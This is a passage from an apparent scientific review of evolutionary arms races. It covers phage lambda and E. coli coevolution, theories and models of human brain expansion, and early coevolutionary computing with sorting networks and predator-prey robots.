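An arms race that seems to be over can start again, as experiments with phage lambda show. The phage normally enters *E. coli* through a surface protein called LamB, and the bacteria become resistant by making much less of it. *Repeatability and contingency in the evolution of a key innovation in phage lambda* (Meyer and colleagues, 2012) found that the phage could evolve to enter through a different protein, OmpF, which required four mutations in a single gene. The New York Times (2012) reported that Justin Meyer put the chance of all four arising at once at about one in a thousand trillion trillion, yet lambda repeatedly acquired them within weeks.

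The virus could gain the new ability because the earlier mutations were already useful. In *Host coevolution alters the adaptive landscape of a virus*, Burmeister, Lenski and Meyer (2016) studied six phages that had some of the mutations but not yet the new ability. All six attached to the original bacteria much faster than their ancestor did.

The bacteria's evolution also helped lambda evolve to use the new receptor. *Host-parasite coevolution promotes innovation through deformations in fitness landscapes* reports the effects of lambda's mutations, measured on bacteria from different stages of the race. Selection favoured the first mutation only when the original bacteria were present, and the later ones only after resistant bacteria had appeared. When researchers replayed the experiment with the bacteria's evolution artificially accelerated, lambda never evolved to use the new receptor.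 This is unusually direct evidence that an opponent's changes can lead to a new ability, and it suggests that an opponent that improves too quickly can prevent one.

The bacteria responded with mutations in OmpF. *Sustained coevolution of phage Lambda and Escherichia coli* reports that they also disabled a transport system in the inner membrane that lambda normally needs to get its DNA into the cell. Some of the evolved phages no longer needed this system and could infect bacteria that lacked the genes for it. Koskella and Brockhurst suggest that long arms races may be common when a phage meets a new host or a receptor it has not used before. On this view, the arms race continued past the point where it would usually end because lambda had begun to use a new receptor.

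### Bacteria in company

Nearly all these experiments paired one bacterium with one phage. In *Bacteria–phage (co)evolution is constrained in a synthetic community*, Castledine, Padfield and colleagues (2025) grew three coexisting soil bacteria, each with its own phage, for eight weeks, both as separate pairs and as a community. Two of the three phages went extinct within about four weeks in both settings. The *Variovorax* phage disappeared after nearly all its hosts had become resistant. The *Pseudomonas* phage (a different phage from Φ2) disappeared probably because it was poorly adapted to its hosts, few of which had become resistant.

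Only *Ochrobactrum* and its phage lasted the full eight weeks. After two weeks, 54 per cent of the bacteria sampled were resistant to the phage when the pair grew without the other species, but none were resistant in the community. By week six, only 4 per cent of those in the community were resistant. Even when the pair grew separately, the phage became more infective over time without a corresponding increase in the bacteria's resistance.

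The cost of resistance doesn't seem to explain the difference. Resistant *Ochrobactrum* reached the same density as susceptible ones after a week, with or without competitors. Dennehy warns that laboratory tests can miss costs that matter in the wild, such as the loss of the hair-like structures that a plant bacterium uses to hold on to leaves. But Castledine and colleagues tested their bacteria in much the same conditions in which they had evolved, so such a cost could not have held resistance back. They think it more likely that competition reduced the number of bacteria, so there were fewer encounters with phages and fewer new mutations. Because researchers usually study pairs they already know coevolve, the published experiments may exaggerate how often arms races begin.

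## Human brain expansion: the social hypotheses and the comparative evidence

Several theorists have proposed that the human brain grew through an arms race among our ancestors. In Dawkins and Krebs's classification, this would be a symmetric race within a species, since the rivals competed for the same mates, allies and food. It is harder to study than a race between bacteria and phages because researchers cannot revive *Homo erectus* and test it against modern humans. The evidence consists mainly of fossil skulls, which show brain size but not cognitive ability, and comparisons among living primates.

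### Two million years of growth

DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021), in *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, compiled 985 skull capacities to find when the rate of brain growth changed. *Australopithecus*, an early relative of ours, had a brain of about 450 cubic centimetres (cc), a fifth larger than a chimpanzee's, and its size hardly changed between 3.5 and 2 million years ago. About 2.1 million years ago, growth accelerated to a rate that would multiply brain volume by $10^{0.35} \approx 2.2$ every million years. About 1.49 million years ago, it slowed to a factor of $10^{0.19} \approx 1.5$ per million years. Starting from 450 cc, these rates give roughly 735 cc at 1.49 million years ago and 1,410 cc today, close to the size of fossil *Homo sapiens* brains. The calculation leaves out two late species with small brains, *Homo naledi* and *Homo floresiensis*.

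The human brain uses a great deal of energy. *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022) puts its share of the body's resting energy use at about 20 per cent in adults, 52 per cent in infants and 66 per cent at its peak in childhood. A brain this large can evolve because its benefits have grown or because food has improved enough to support it. Social hypotheses mostly concern the benefits.

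If brains and social life drove each other's growth, brain growth might accelerate over time. *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) reports such a pattern in 285 skulls. Relative to body mass, brains grew within species over time, and they grew faster in later species. Püschel and colleagues consider this consistent with a feedback between brain size and social life, culture, technology or language, but the pattern alone is not enough to distinguish among these.

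In *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, Gingerich (2022) found two bursts of brain growth, separated by stasis from 1.5 to 0.7 million years ago. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (2023) argues that growth this uneven does not fit social processes within a species. However, arms races can stall and restart, as phage lambda's race with *E. coli* did when the phage evolved to use a new receptor. A social explanation would still have to account for what stopped the race for 800,000 years and what restarted it.

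Hubbe and Harvati (2026), in *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo*, question whether there was steady selection for larger brains. They measured landmarks on fossil braincases and compared six models of change, penalising those with more parameters. In the lineage leading to *Homo sapiens*, the main change in shape was that the braincase became taller and wider. Random drift received 96 per cent of the statistical support for this change, and gradual directional selection less than 4 per cent. A model of stasis best fitted overall size.

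This is weaker evidence against selection than it looks, because the lineage has only six time steps and directional selection fitted the main change in shape better before the penalty for extra parameters was applied. Hubbe and Harvati also acknowledge that six steps are too few to test properly for short bursts of selection. They suggest that meat and cooking may have removed limits on brain size, which would make easier access to energy a large part of the explanation.

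### Whether the growth stopped or reversed

DeSilva and colleagues also reported that human brains began to shrink about 3,000 years ago, at a rate that implies a loss of about 11 per cent since then. They suggested that people who can draw on the knowledge of a large society need less brain. Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction*, objected to the sample. The series covered almost ten million years, but more than half the skulls dated from the last hundred. Only 23 dated from between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago, and these came from places as far apart as England, Mali and China. When Villmoare and Grabowski averaged the modern human skulls within each century, so that every century counted equally, the change disappeared.

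DeSilva's team replied in *Human brains have shrunk* (2023) that this kind of averaging can give one unusual skull as much weight as hundreds of others. They listed 19 studies that had found a decrease, averaging 8.5 per cent. In their own revised data, 136 *Homo sapiens* skulls more than 11,700 years old averaged 1,458 cc, against about 1,304 cc for recent people. This makes some decline likely, but comparing these two groups cannot date it to 3,000 years ago. The estimated size of the decline also depends on which modern people researchers measure. With another widely used modern average, the team's estimate of the drop over the past 3,000 years falls from 159 to 117 cc.

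Neither team finds a trend in *Homo sapiens* brain volume between 300,000 and 12,000 years ago. If competition between people drove the earlier growth, it had stopped adding volume by then, although people presumably went on competing. The energy needed for a larger brain or the difficulty of giving birth to a larger head could have set a limit, or selection could have kept acting on abilities that do not require more volume. But the plateau is in dispute, because Püschel and colleagues report that brains grew relative to body mass within *Homo sapiens*.

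### Who was racing whom

Alison Jolly, who studied lemurs in Madagascar, argued in 1966 that group life had shaped primate intelligence. Lemurs live in groups much like those of monkeys but are worse at solving problems with objects, so she thought complex social life had come first. Ten years later, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey added the idea of a race in *The Social Function of Intellect*. Rivals can become harder to outwit over generations, because the descendants of those who outwit others inherit their ability and then compete with one another. Humphrey called this an evolutionary "ratchet". Nuts, by contrast, do not become harder to open because monkeys have learned to open them. Jolly's argument requires only that group life be difficult, whereas Humphrey's requires it to become more difficult as primates become more intelligent.

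The Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, which Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten developed in a 1988 book, stresses outwitting rivals through deception, alliance and manipulation. If a young baboon can trick an adult into leaving its food, adults that see through the trick eat better, and young baboons then need a better trick. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* identifies this as one of the two main hypotheses that could produce runaway growth. (The other is that brains and accumulated culture drove each other's growth.)

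Deception need not escalate, however. In the model from *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception* (2013), animals that cooperate conditionally create opportunities for deceivers, but deception lasts only if it works less well as it becomes more common. Conditional cooperators and deceivers can then settle into a stable mixture without either having to keep becoming more intelligent.

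Robin Dunbar connected the social brain hypothesis to group size. Larger groups give primates better protection from predators, but each member has more relationships to keep track of. If a species moves into more dangerous country and needs groups of 50 instead of 20, selection favors larger brains only until the animals can manage groups of 50. This process is therefore not an arms race unless something keeps making the groups larger.

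The biologist Richard Alexander argued that our ancestors became ecologically dominant, meaning that other people had become a greater threat to them than predators, hunger or climate. People then needed to belong to groups that could defeat other groups, and every gain in size or coordination on one side put pressure on the other. Mark Flinn, David Geary and Carol Ward developed this argument in *Ecological Dominance, Social Competition, and Coalitionary Arms Races* (2005).

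The idea would explain why brains expanded so much more in one lineage than in other social primates, which never escaped their other enemies to the same degree. But comparisons between species can hardly test it, because only one living primate has become dominant in this sense. Most of the comparative evidence therefore concerns Dunbar's hypothesis, which does not in itself involve an arms race.

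### Group size, deception and diet

In 1992 Dunbar compared 38 genera of primates using the neocortex ratio, which is the volume of the neocortex (the brain's outer layer, which handles much of perception and reasoning) divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. Genera with a higher ratio lived in larger groups. The equation he published the following year relates average group size $N$ to the ratio $C$:

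$$\log_{10} N = 0.093 + 3.389 \, \log_{10} C.$$

Across primate genera, the ratio of neocortex volume to the volume of the rest of the brain accounted for 76 per cent of the variation in group size. The human ratio is about 4.1, which gives a predicted group size of 148. This prediction is the source of the popular claim that a person can maintain about 150 relationships.

Byrne and Nadia Corp tested the Machiavellian version in 2004, using records of deception that Byrne and Whiten had collected from field researchers. After adjusting for how intensively people had studied each species, they found that species with a larger neocortex deceived more often, while group size and the size of the rest of the brain made no significant difference. Deception rates test the hypothesis more directly than group size does, because deception is the behaviour the hypothesis is about. But the records depend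 on what observers noticed and thought worth reporting, and some observers may have recognised deception more readily in chimpanzees than in lemurs.

Larger samples then began to favour diet. *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (DeCasien, Williams and Higham, 2017) compared 144 species using newer family trees. After allowing for body size and shared ancestry, it found that diet predicted brain size but several measures of social life did not. Fruit eaters had larger brains than leaf eaters. Finding fruit may require a good memory, since it ripens in different places at different times, or fruit may provide more energy than leaves.

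In the same year Powell, Isler and Barton (2017), in *Re-evaluating the link between brain size and behavioural ecology in primates*, found that results changed from one dataset to another, even with the same species and explanatory variables. They concluded that correlations with brain size are a doubtful guide to what selected for intelligence. Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind (2019), in *Whatever you want*, showed that the results depend as much on the choice of variables. They ran all 63 combinations of six common predictors, and different combinations supported different explanations. Body size accounts for most of the differences in brain size between species, and the predictors overlap, so the small remainder can be attributed to several explanations.

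Grabowski and colleagues estimated the size of that remainder. Across 128 species, body mass alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in brain size, and diet, mating system and group size together explained about a third of the rest. A change from males and females ranging separately to mixed groups in which both sexes have several mates was associated with a brain about three times as large, if the difference lasted for the whole 73 million years of the family tree. Doubling group size was associated with a brain 2.7 per cent smaller over the same period, an effect that came from lemurs and their close relatives. The kind of society therefore seemed to matter, but not the number of its members, which is a problem for a hypothesis about group size. A change to eating leaves was associated with a smaller brain, by up to about half, though the margin of error was wide. Grabowski and colleagues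 think leaf eaters' brains shrank as their digestive systems grew, and that fruit eaters' brains did not necessarily grow.

Researchers disagree partly because they measure different things. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, compared 44 published analyses. They found that social life was consistently related to absolute brain volume and to the neocortex, and diet to brain size relative to body size. Researchers who think intelligence depends on the amount of neocortex will therefore tend to find support for the social hypothesis, and those who correct for body size, for diet.

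Studies since 2024 have not resolved whether social or ecological demands better explain brain size. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* (2024) found that the distance a species travels each day reliably predicted the size of two areas at the front of the brain. Population density, used as a measure of social life, was a less reliable predictor because the result could depend on three or four species. *Social fish have larger brains and greater relative telencephalon sizes* (2025) supports the social hypothesis with comparisons within species of wild fish, which avoid many of the differences that complicate comparisons between species. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion for octopuses, squid and their relatives. Large brains can evidently evolve without a demanding social life, but this does not tell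 us what happened in apes.

### One correlation, two histories

Brain size could correlate perfectly with group size whether or not an arms race had enlarged the brains. Suppose three monkey species live in groups of 10, 30 and 90 and have brains of 50, 70 and 90 cc. Two different histories could produce these figures. In one, monkeys in larger groups needed larger brains to keep track of their companions, and brains grew until they were large enough. In the other, there was an arms race. More intelligent monkeys gained at their neighbours' expense, so each generation faced more intelligent rivals than the last. Brains stopped growing when extra tissue used more energy than an advantage over rivals was worth, and they grew more in large groups because those groups contained more rivals.

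To tell these social hypotheses apart, a researcher would need to know whether brains kept growing while groups stayed the same size, and whether a clever animal lost its advantage as its neighbours caught up. Fossil skulls preserve neither group size nor the intelligence of rivals, and there is no independent measure of ability that could show whether animals improved while their success relative to each other stayed the same.

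Causation might even run the other way, with larger brains allowing larger groups, whatever made the brains grow. Shultz and Dunbar used path analysis, a method of comparing possible causal chains among related variables, and found that neocortex size predicts group size. *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* (2017) notes that virtually all the evidence in this field is correlational.

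The history of primate brains gives some evidence on whether they grew without limit. In *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, Dunbar (2026) found that brains tend to grow after bodies have grown. In monkeys and apes, they grow past the size expected for the body and then settle at a stable level. This could happen because brains had become large enough to meet some demand, or because an arms race stopped when larger brains needed too much energy. In *Reconstructing the ups and downs of primate brain evolution*, Montgomery, Capellini and colleagues (2010) used 37 living and 23 extinct species and found that brains had generally grown but had shrunk along several branches. Humphrey's ratchet was supposed to prevent such reversals, so if social competition was favoring larger brains in those lineages, something else outweighed it.

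### Why brain size is a poor measure of ability

All these studies treat a large brain as a sign of intelligence, but the two are only loosely related. Albert Einstein's brain was about 1,291 cc, slightly below DeSilva's average for recent people. *Homo floresiensis* had a brain of around 430 cc, smaller than that of *Australopithecus*, yet *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* (2024) reports that it made sophisticated tools. Size is also a poor guide to how a brain is organised, and reorganisation could improve an ability without enlarging the brain.

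Tests of living animals measure ability more directly. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tasks to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. On tasks about the physical world, such as finding hidden objects and comparing quantities, children and chimpanzees both succeeded about 68 per cent of the time, and orangutans 59 per cent. On social tasks, such as following a gaze and learning a solution by watching someone, the children succeeded about 74 per cent of the time and the apes about half as often.

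So the children's much larger brains gave them no general advantage at that age. If a social arms race had produced an intelligence that transferred to any kind of problem, they might be expected to do better on the physical tasks too. Human adults do better on these, but they have had years of language and teaching. The social tasks also involved human experimenters, which probably put the apes at a disadvantage. They measured skills that are as useful for learning from others and working with them as for outwitting them, so the result does not favour the Machiavellian hypothesis in particular.

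Later experiments with the same tasks further weakened the evidence linking performance to brain size. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* found that monkeys did about as well as apes despite having smaller brains, and *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* found the same for ravens. Either the tasks don't test what apes' larger brains are for, or brain size is a poor guide to the abilities the tasks measure.

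Researchers can also test the social hypothesis without measuring brain size, by comparing closely related species that live in different kinds of society. Macaques suit this test because some species have strict hierarchies and others are much more tolerant. *Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind* (2025) found that the two kinds differed in temperament but were similar in theory of mind, the ability to work out what others see, know or intend. This ability is central to both deception and cooperation, but a large difference in how the monkeys compete and get along had not produced a clear difference in it.

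## Human brain expansion: models of the arms race and its rivals

Correlations between brain size and group size or diet cannot show whether an arms race enlarged the human brain. Several biologists have therefore built models in which larger brains have drawbacks and individuals compete, cooperate, look for food or learn from one another. These models can show whether a proposed cause would produce large brains at all, how long that would take, and what would end the growth, but they cannot establish what happened to our ancestors.

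### Competing for mates

*The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence* (Gavrilets and Vose, 2006) simulates the Machiavellian hypothesis in groups of 50 to 150 individuals. Genes control learning ability, which runs from 0 to 1, and cerebral capacity, roughly the number of strategies a brain can hold. Occasionally a male invents a strategy for outdoing other males, and others may learn it from him. More useful strategies tend to be harder to learn.

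A male's social skill $m$ is the sum of the values of all the strategies he knows. The probability that male $i$ beats male $j$ in a contest is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(m_i-m_j)/2}}.$$

Males who win more contests father more children. With the model's default settings, a male who wins half his contests has one mate on average, and a male who wins them all has ten. If one male is two units better than everyone else, he wins 73 per cent of his contests and has about 3.5 mates. Once the other males catch up, he again wins half his contests and has one mate, even though his own ability has not declined. He still has the larger brain, which lowers an individual's chance of surviving to adulthood.

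At first, capacity and learning ability barely change, because each reduces survival and is useless without both the other trait and something to learn from others. This dormant phase ends when one trait drifts upwards by chance and stays high long enough for a mutation in the other to appear, which takes 5,000 to 25,000 generations with realistic settings. In the "cognitive explosion" that follows, each increase in either trait lets a male learn more than his rivals, and both traits reach high levels within another 5,000 to 10,000 generations. Growth then levels off in a saturation phase.

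Gavrilets and Vose conclude that their mechanism could produce considerable intelligence in 10,000 to 20,000 generations, or 250,000 to 500,000 years at 25 years per generation. They wanted to explain a burst of brain growth that lasted a couple of hundred thousand years. Fossil skulls show growth over about two million years, so a single burst of this kind is too short to account for all of it.

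Gavrilets and Vose attribute the levelling-off to the reduced survival that comes with a large brain, but their results support this only in part. Learning ability did settle at about a third of its maximum, where the loss in survival balanced the gain in mates. Capacity, however, rose most of the way to the ceiling they had set. In one set of runs with a ceiling of 64, it averaged 57 when the most successful males could have 20 mates, 54.5 when they could have ten, and 47.5 when they could have five. Higher ceilings led to higher capacity. Capacity rose so far because, under the model's survival formula, an individual with both traits at their maximum survives to adulthood 78 per cent as often as one with neither, which is a small loss beside a possible tenfold gain in mates. If survival falls more steeply with the size of a real brain, growth would stop sooner.

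The contest rule also makes escalation almost inevitable. Because each male's skill is a single number, no strategy can work against one kind of rival and fail against another, so the males cannot evolve in cycles as bacteria and phages often do. Their ability rose in that they knew more strategies, but the strategies became simpler, because simple ones are easier to learn and so spread faster than more useful but complicated ones.

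Gavrilets and Vose suggest that a brain that evolved for social competition could then cope with technology, language and the natural environment. Their simulation contains none of these, so it does not test whether the ability would transfer. They also acknowledge that the simulation does not explain why the explosion happened only in the human lineage.

### Cooperating with partners who may cheat

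Males in this simulation gain nothing from one another except strategies to copy. McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012), in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, studied what happens when individuals can also gain by working together. They evolved small neural networks that repeatedly played one of two games. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 6 points if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 7 and the cooperator gets 1. In a single round, a player always scores more by defecting. In the snowdrift game, the corresponding scores are 5, 1, 8 and 2, so a player facing a defector scores more by cooperating.

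Each network received both players' scores from the previous round and produced a probability of cooperating in the next. Mutations added or removed nodes for computation and for memory, up to ten of each. A network's fitness was its average score minus a penalty that grew with its number of nodes. In each of 50,000 generations, fifty networks played one another, and those with higher fitness left more offspring.

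Selection for larger networks was strongest when cooperation was starting to spread. At that stage, a network benefited from distinguishing partners that returned cooperation from partners that exploited it, which required memory. Many networks evolved strategies like tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, and some retaliated only after two or more defections. Others cooperated at first and then began to defect. Game theorists already knew similar strategies, so an expert could have predicted much of what evolved.

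Once cooperation became common, intelligence lost its advantage. A network that had no nodes and always cooperated could do well without the fitness penalty of a brain, so such networks spread. Defectors could exploit them, and cooperation fell again. These cycles resemble fluctuating selection more than escalation.

McNally and colleagues also report a Machiavellian arms race. In the snowdrift game, selection for larger networks was stronger when more of the population played strategies that responded to the partner's behaviour, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.24 for the two main types. In the prisoner's dilemma, this happened only when at least half of all moves were cooperative. Intelligent opponents can therefore make intelligence more valuable. But strong selection at a given moment is not enough for a continuing rise in intelligence, and the networks had little room for one because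 they had at most 20 nodes and only one game to play.

### Paying for the brain in food

Both simulations assign an arbitrary penalty to brain size. *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (González-Forero and Gardner, 2018) instead uses measurements of how much energy the brain and other tissues need, so it can predict brain size in kilograms. Its model divides a female's body into brain, reproductive tissue and everything else, and natural selection determines how much energy goes into growing each at each age. The brain learns and stores skills, which she uses to obtain more energy.

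Females face four kinds of challenge: alone against nature, with a partner against nature, alone against a rival, and with a partner against a rival pair. Let $P_j$ be the share of challenges of kind $j$, $c_j$ the female's competence at them (including her partner's contribution, if she has one), and $d_j$ their difficulty. Leaving out the help that mothers give to the young, the efficiency with which she obtains energy is

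$$e = \sum_{j=1}^{4} P_j\,\frac{c_j}{c_j+d_j}.$$

A challenge against nature has a fixed difficulty, but a contest gets harder as rivals become more competent. Suppose everyone's competence rises from 1 to 3. Against a natural challenge of difficulty 1, their success rate rises from 50 to 75 per cent. Against rivals who have improved equally, it stays at 50 per cent, and everyone now has a larger brain to feed. In the accompanying commentary *Sizing up human brain evolution*, McElreath (2018) gives this difference as the reason ecological challenges reward extra skill more than competition does.

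González-Forero and Gardner searched for the mix of challenges that best reproduced an adult woman's brain of about 1.3 kilograms and body of about 50 kilograms. The best match was about 60 per cent challenges faced alone against nature, 30 per cent faced with a partner against nature, 10 per cent between groups, and none between individuals. These percentages are not shares of the brain's growth, because only the solitary challenges against nature enlarged the brain in their model. Cooperation made it smaller, because a female with a skilled partner needs less skill herself. Competition between groups usually did the same, because it also involves relying on an ally. For Neanderthals, whose brains were larger than ours, the best match was 80 per cent solitary challenges and 20 per cent cooperative ones.

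Competition between individuals could enlarge the brain, but only if learning had weakly diminishing returns, that is, if further skills improved the food supply nearly as much as earlier ones. Even then, the contests left so little energy for growth that bodies ended up smaller than ours and brains larger. When competition was moderately common, growing a brain or a body could stop being worthwhile, and females put their energy into early reproduction instead. Competition between groups, with a good deal of cooperation, could start an arms race in brain size, but brain size then either cycled up and down or collapsed. In Gavrilets and Vose's simulation, brains stayed large despite the costs.

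The two models differ on the effect of rivalry largely because their rivals compete for different things. In the simulation of mating, females give birth at the same rate however intelligent the males become, and contests decide only who the fathers are. In the energy model, intelligent rivals make food harder to obtain, which leaves everyone less energy for the brain. The energy model has no males and no competition for mates, so it cannot rule out the mechanism Gavrilets and Vose proposed.

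There are also reasons not to take the figure of 60 per cent literally. Nine of the model's settings, such as the effectiveness of skills, lacked firm measurements, so González-Forero and Gardner chose values within reasonable ranges that reproduced human growth well when all challenges were ecological. Earlier work with the same values had already produced Neanderthal-sized brains from ecology alone, so the search was probably biased towards ecology from the start. The search also had three shares to vary freely (the fourth follows, because they add up to 100 per cent) but only two numbers to match for each species, the adult brain and body masses. McElreath adds that some predictions are sensitive to details such as how skill translates into reproductive success.

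*Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) followed the same model through evolutionary time, whereas the earlier work had calculated only the endpoint. Under the conditions that had best matched modern humans, adult brain size in the model evolved from about 0.6 to 1.3 kilograms, starting from ancestors resembling australopithecines. Under the same conditions, ancestors with small bodies could lose their brains altogether.

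González-Forero also found that natural selection in the model acted directly on the number of mature ovarian follicles (the structures that release eggs), which determines fertility, and never on the brain. Brains grew because mutations that enlarged them also tended to increase the number of follicles later in life. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) therefore describes the human-sized brain in the model as a spandrel, a by-product of selection for something else. The paper acknowledges that this follows necessarily from the assumptions that survival is constant and fertility depends only on follicles. The brain is still useful in the model because it brings in the energy that growth and reproduction require.

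González-Forero and Gómez-Robles then compared the simulated path with the fossils, which is a harder test than matching adult sizes. The path to *Homo sapiens* fitted fairly well, but simulated Neanderthals and *Homo heidelbergensis* reached their full brain size within about 1.1 million years of a *Homo habilis*-like ancestor, much sooner than the fossils indicate. Simulated *Homo habilis* reached the right brain size only after swinging between 400 and almost 1,000 grams, probably because the simulation changed the conditions too abruptly at the start.

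### Knowledge that accumulates

Human-sized brains evolved in the energy model only when learning had weakly diminishing returns. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture might provide such returns, because someone who has mastered the basic skills can go on learning from what others know. Their model does not include culture explicitly, but *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) does, and it offers the main alternative to an arms race as an explanation of runaway growth.

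Their hypothesis is that brains evolved to store and manage useful knowledge of any kind, from finding water to deceiving rivals. In their simulation, an individual with a brain of size $b$ and no knowledge dies before reproducing with probability $b^2/10{,}000$, which is 25 per cent at size 50 and 100 per cent at size 100. Knowledge reduces the risk, but brain size limits how much knowledge an individual can hold.

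Individuals learn either by themselves or from others. Suppose a brain of size 50 can hold 50 units of knowledge, and its owner discovers 25 on average by learning alone. Copying someone who has 40 units gives them 38 on average if copying is 95 per cent accurate, and 30 if it is 75 per cent accurate. The results vary, so a few learners end up knowing more than the person they copied. If the next generation chooses to learn from them, knowledge accumulates until it fills the available brains, and the benefits of a larger brain then outweigh its drawbacks. Groups that know more can also support more people, who make more discoveries and give learners more people to copy.

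This feedback can drive brain growth without any rival improving. People in the simulation do compete, because those who know more than their neighbours can have more children. But someone who knows where to find water is safer from thirst even if all the neighbours know it too, so gains in knowledge do not cancel out the way gains in a contest do.

The take-off requires a narrow set of conditions. Copying has to be accurate compared with what people can discover alone, and reproduction must not be too unequal. If a few individuals have most of the children, brains grow quickly at first, but the population loses the variety that social learning depends on and becomes more likely to die out. In contrast, Gavrilets and Vose found that brains grew larger when the most successful males could have more mates.

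Muthukrishna and colleagues expect brain growth to stop when larger heads make birth too difficult. Knowledge can still increase after that, because people can specialise, teach more accurately and spend longer learning. This would explain the disputed plateau in *Homo sapiens* brain volume. Large brains would also still depend on culture, so selection would favour smaller ones again if people lost knowledge or copied less accurately.

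The evidence for the hypothesis is still indirect. Muthukrishna and colleagues found similar patterns in their simulated species and in published correlations among brain size, group size, social learning and the length of childhood, but such correlations are a weak test. Unexpectedly, some simulated animals that learned mostly alone also evolved large brains. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* is consistent with this second path, but the human take-off depends on learning from others.

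### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Rivalry may have caused human brains to grow, but none of these models shows that it probably did. Competition for mates produces larger brains in a simulation with a mild penalty for brain size, while competition for food fails to produce stable, human-sized brains in a model with realistic energy needs. The results for competition between groups are less clear. Muthukrishna and colleagues describe another model by Gavrilets in which group competition selects for the ability to collaborate, but in the energy model it usually makes brains smaller.

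The models also differ on cooperation because they make different assumptions about cheating, which researchers could investigate. McNally's networks need intelligence because their partners may cheat. In the energy model, a partner's skill adds to one's own, and nobody has to work out whom to trust. If early humans spent much of their mental effort on choosing and monitoring partners, cooperation could have favoured larger brains even though it let people share skills.

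Ecology has the strongest quantitative support, because only the energy model predicts actual brain masses and the ages at which brains stop growing, but the settings that favoured ecology weaken this support. The model also assumes that nature never becomes more difficult. According to the prey-size decline hypothesis, discussed in *Through Time and Across Traits*, the animals people hunted became steadily smaller during the Pleistocene (about 2.6 million to 12,000 years ago), which sustained selection for better technology, thinking and cooperation. If so, the demands on the brain could have risen for a long time without an arms race between people.

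Culture would complement this ecological explanation, but stone tools suggest that cumulative culture arose too late to explain the first doubling of brain size. Analyses of the tools date it to the Middle Pleistocene, after about 770,000 years ago. By then *Homo erectus* already had a brain of about 1,000 grams, roughly twice as large as that of *Australopithecus*. This timing agrees with González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, who place the change to weakly diminishing returns between *Homo erectus* and *Homo heidelbergensis*. However, earlier people may have accumulated skills that left no trace in stone.

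Better measurements of how foragers' skills and food returns increase with age would help test the energy model, but McElreath notes that few such data exist. Evidence of how unequally men fathered children as human brains expanded over evolutionary time would help distinguish competition for mates from the cultural explanation, because competition for mates works best with great inequality and the cultural explanation requires less.

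The most direct comparison would put the rival mechanisms into one model with the same energy costs and test each version against the same fossils and growth records. This would take hundreds of thousands of runs, which are now feasible because González-Forero's new method cuts a run from about three days to four minutes. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles have so far compared only one version with the evidence, and only informally. Another version would test the arms race that Gavrilets and Vose proposed by having males compete for mates and both sexes supply the energy for the larger brains that result.

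## Coevolved robots and Core War programs

Around 1990, computer scientists began to build arms races, hoping that competition would produce better designs than ordinary simulated evolution. They soon found that competitors could cycle through the same strategies, lose abilities, or become so unevenly matched that selection stopped. Digital Red Queen, a 2026 experiment in which a language model rewrites programs that fight one another, uses remedies from this early work and runs into some of the same problems.

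### Parasites for sorting networks

A sorting network sorts a list of numbers through a fixed series of steps. Each step compares the numbers in two given positions and swaps them if they are out of order. Networks with fewer steps are more useful. For lists of 16 numbers, human designers had cut the total from 65 steps in 1962 to 60 in 1969. Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, tried to match them by simulated evolution. He let 65,536 networks evolve for up to 5,000 generations, scoring each by the share of test lists it sorted correctly. The best working network had 65 steps.

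One problem was that most tests soon became too easy to separate good networks from slightly better ones. For example, a network for three numbers might compare the first two positions and then the last two. It sorts seven of the eight possible lists of 0s and 1s, but turns 1, 1, 0 into 1, 0, 1. A randomly chosen list therefore has a one in eight chance of exposing the fault.

Hillis therefore added a second population, the "parasites". Each parasite was a set of 10 to 20 test lists and scored a point for every list that the network it tested failed to sort. When a flawed design became common, parasites that exposed the flaw spread, and the design became less common. These runs showed no tendency to get stuck after tens of thousands of generations, and they produced a network with 61 steps. This was one more than the best human design, although Hillis had started every network with the same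 first 32 steps as most of the best networks known. But the improvement from 65 steps to 61 is certain, because anyone can count the steps without reference to the parasites.

### Predators and prey that go in circles

Most contests have no measure of performance that is independent of the opponent. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of jointed blocks, which competed in pairs for control of a cube. How well a creature did depended on its opponent. Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller evolved pursuers and evaders whose eye positions could also evolve. Pursuers usually evolved eyes at the front, like cheetahs, and evaders at the sides or back, like gazelles. Cliff and Miller also reported that both became specialized against their opponents' current tactics.

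In *Co-evolving predator and prey robots* (1998), Nolfi and Floreano showed how such adaptation can fail to produce lasting progress. They simulated small wheeled robots in a walled arena 47 centimetres square. The predator had a camera, while the prey had only short-range sensors but could move twice as fast. A predator won if it touched the prey within 50 simulated seconds. Each side had 100 robots and evolved for 100 generations, and every robot faced the best opponents of the previous ten generations.

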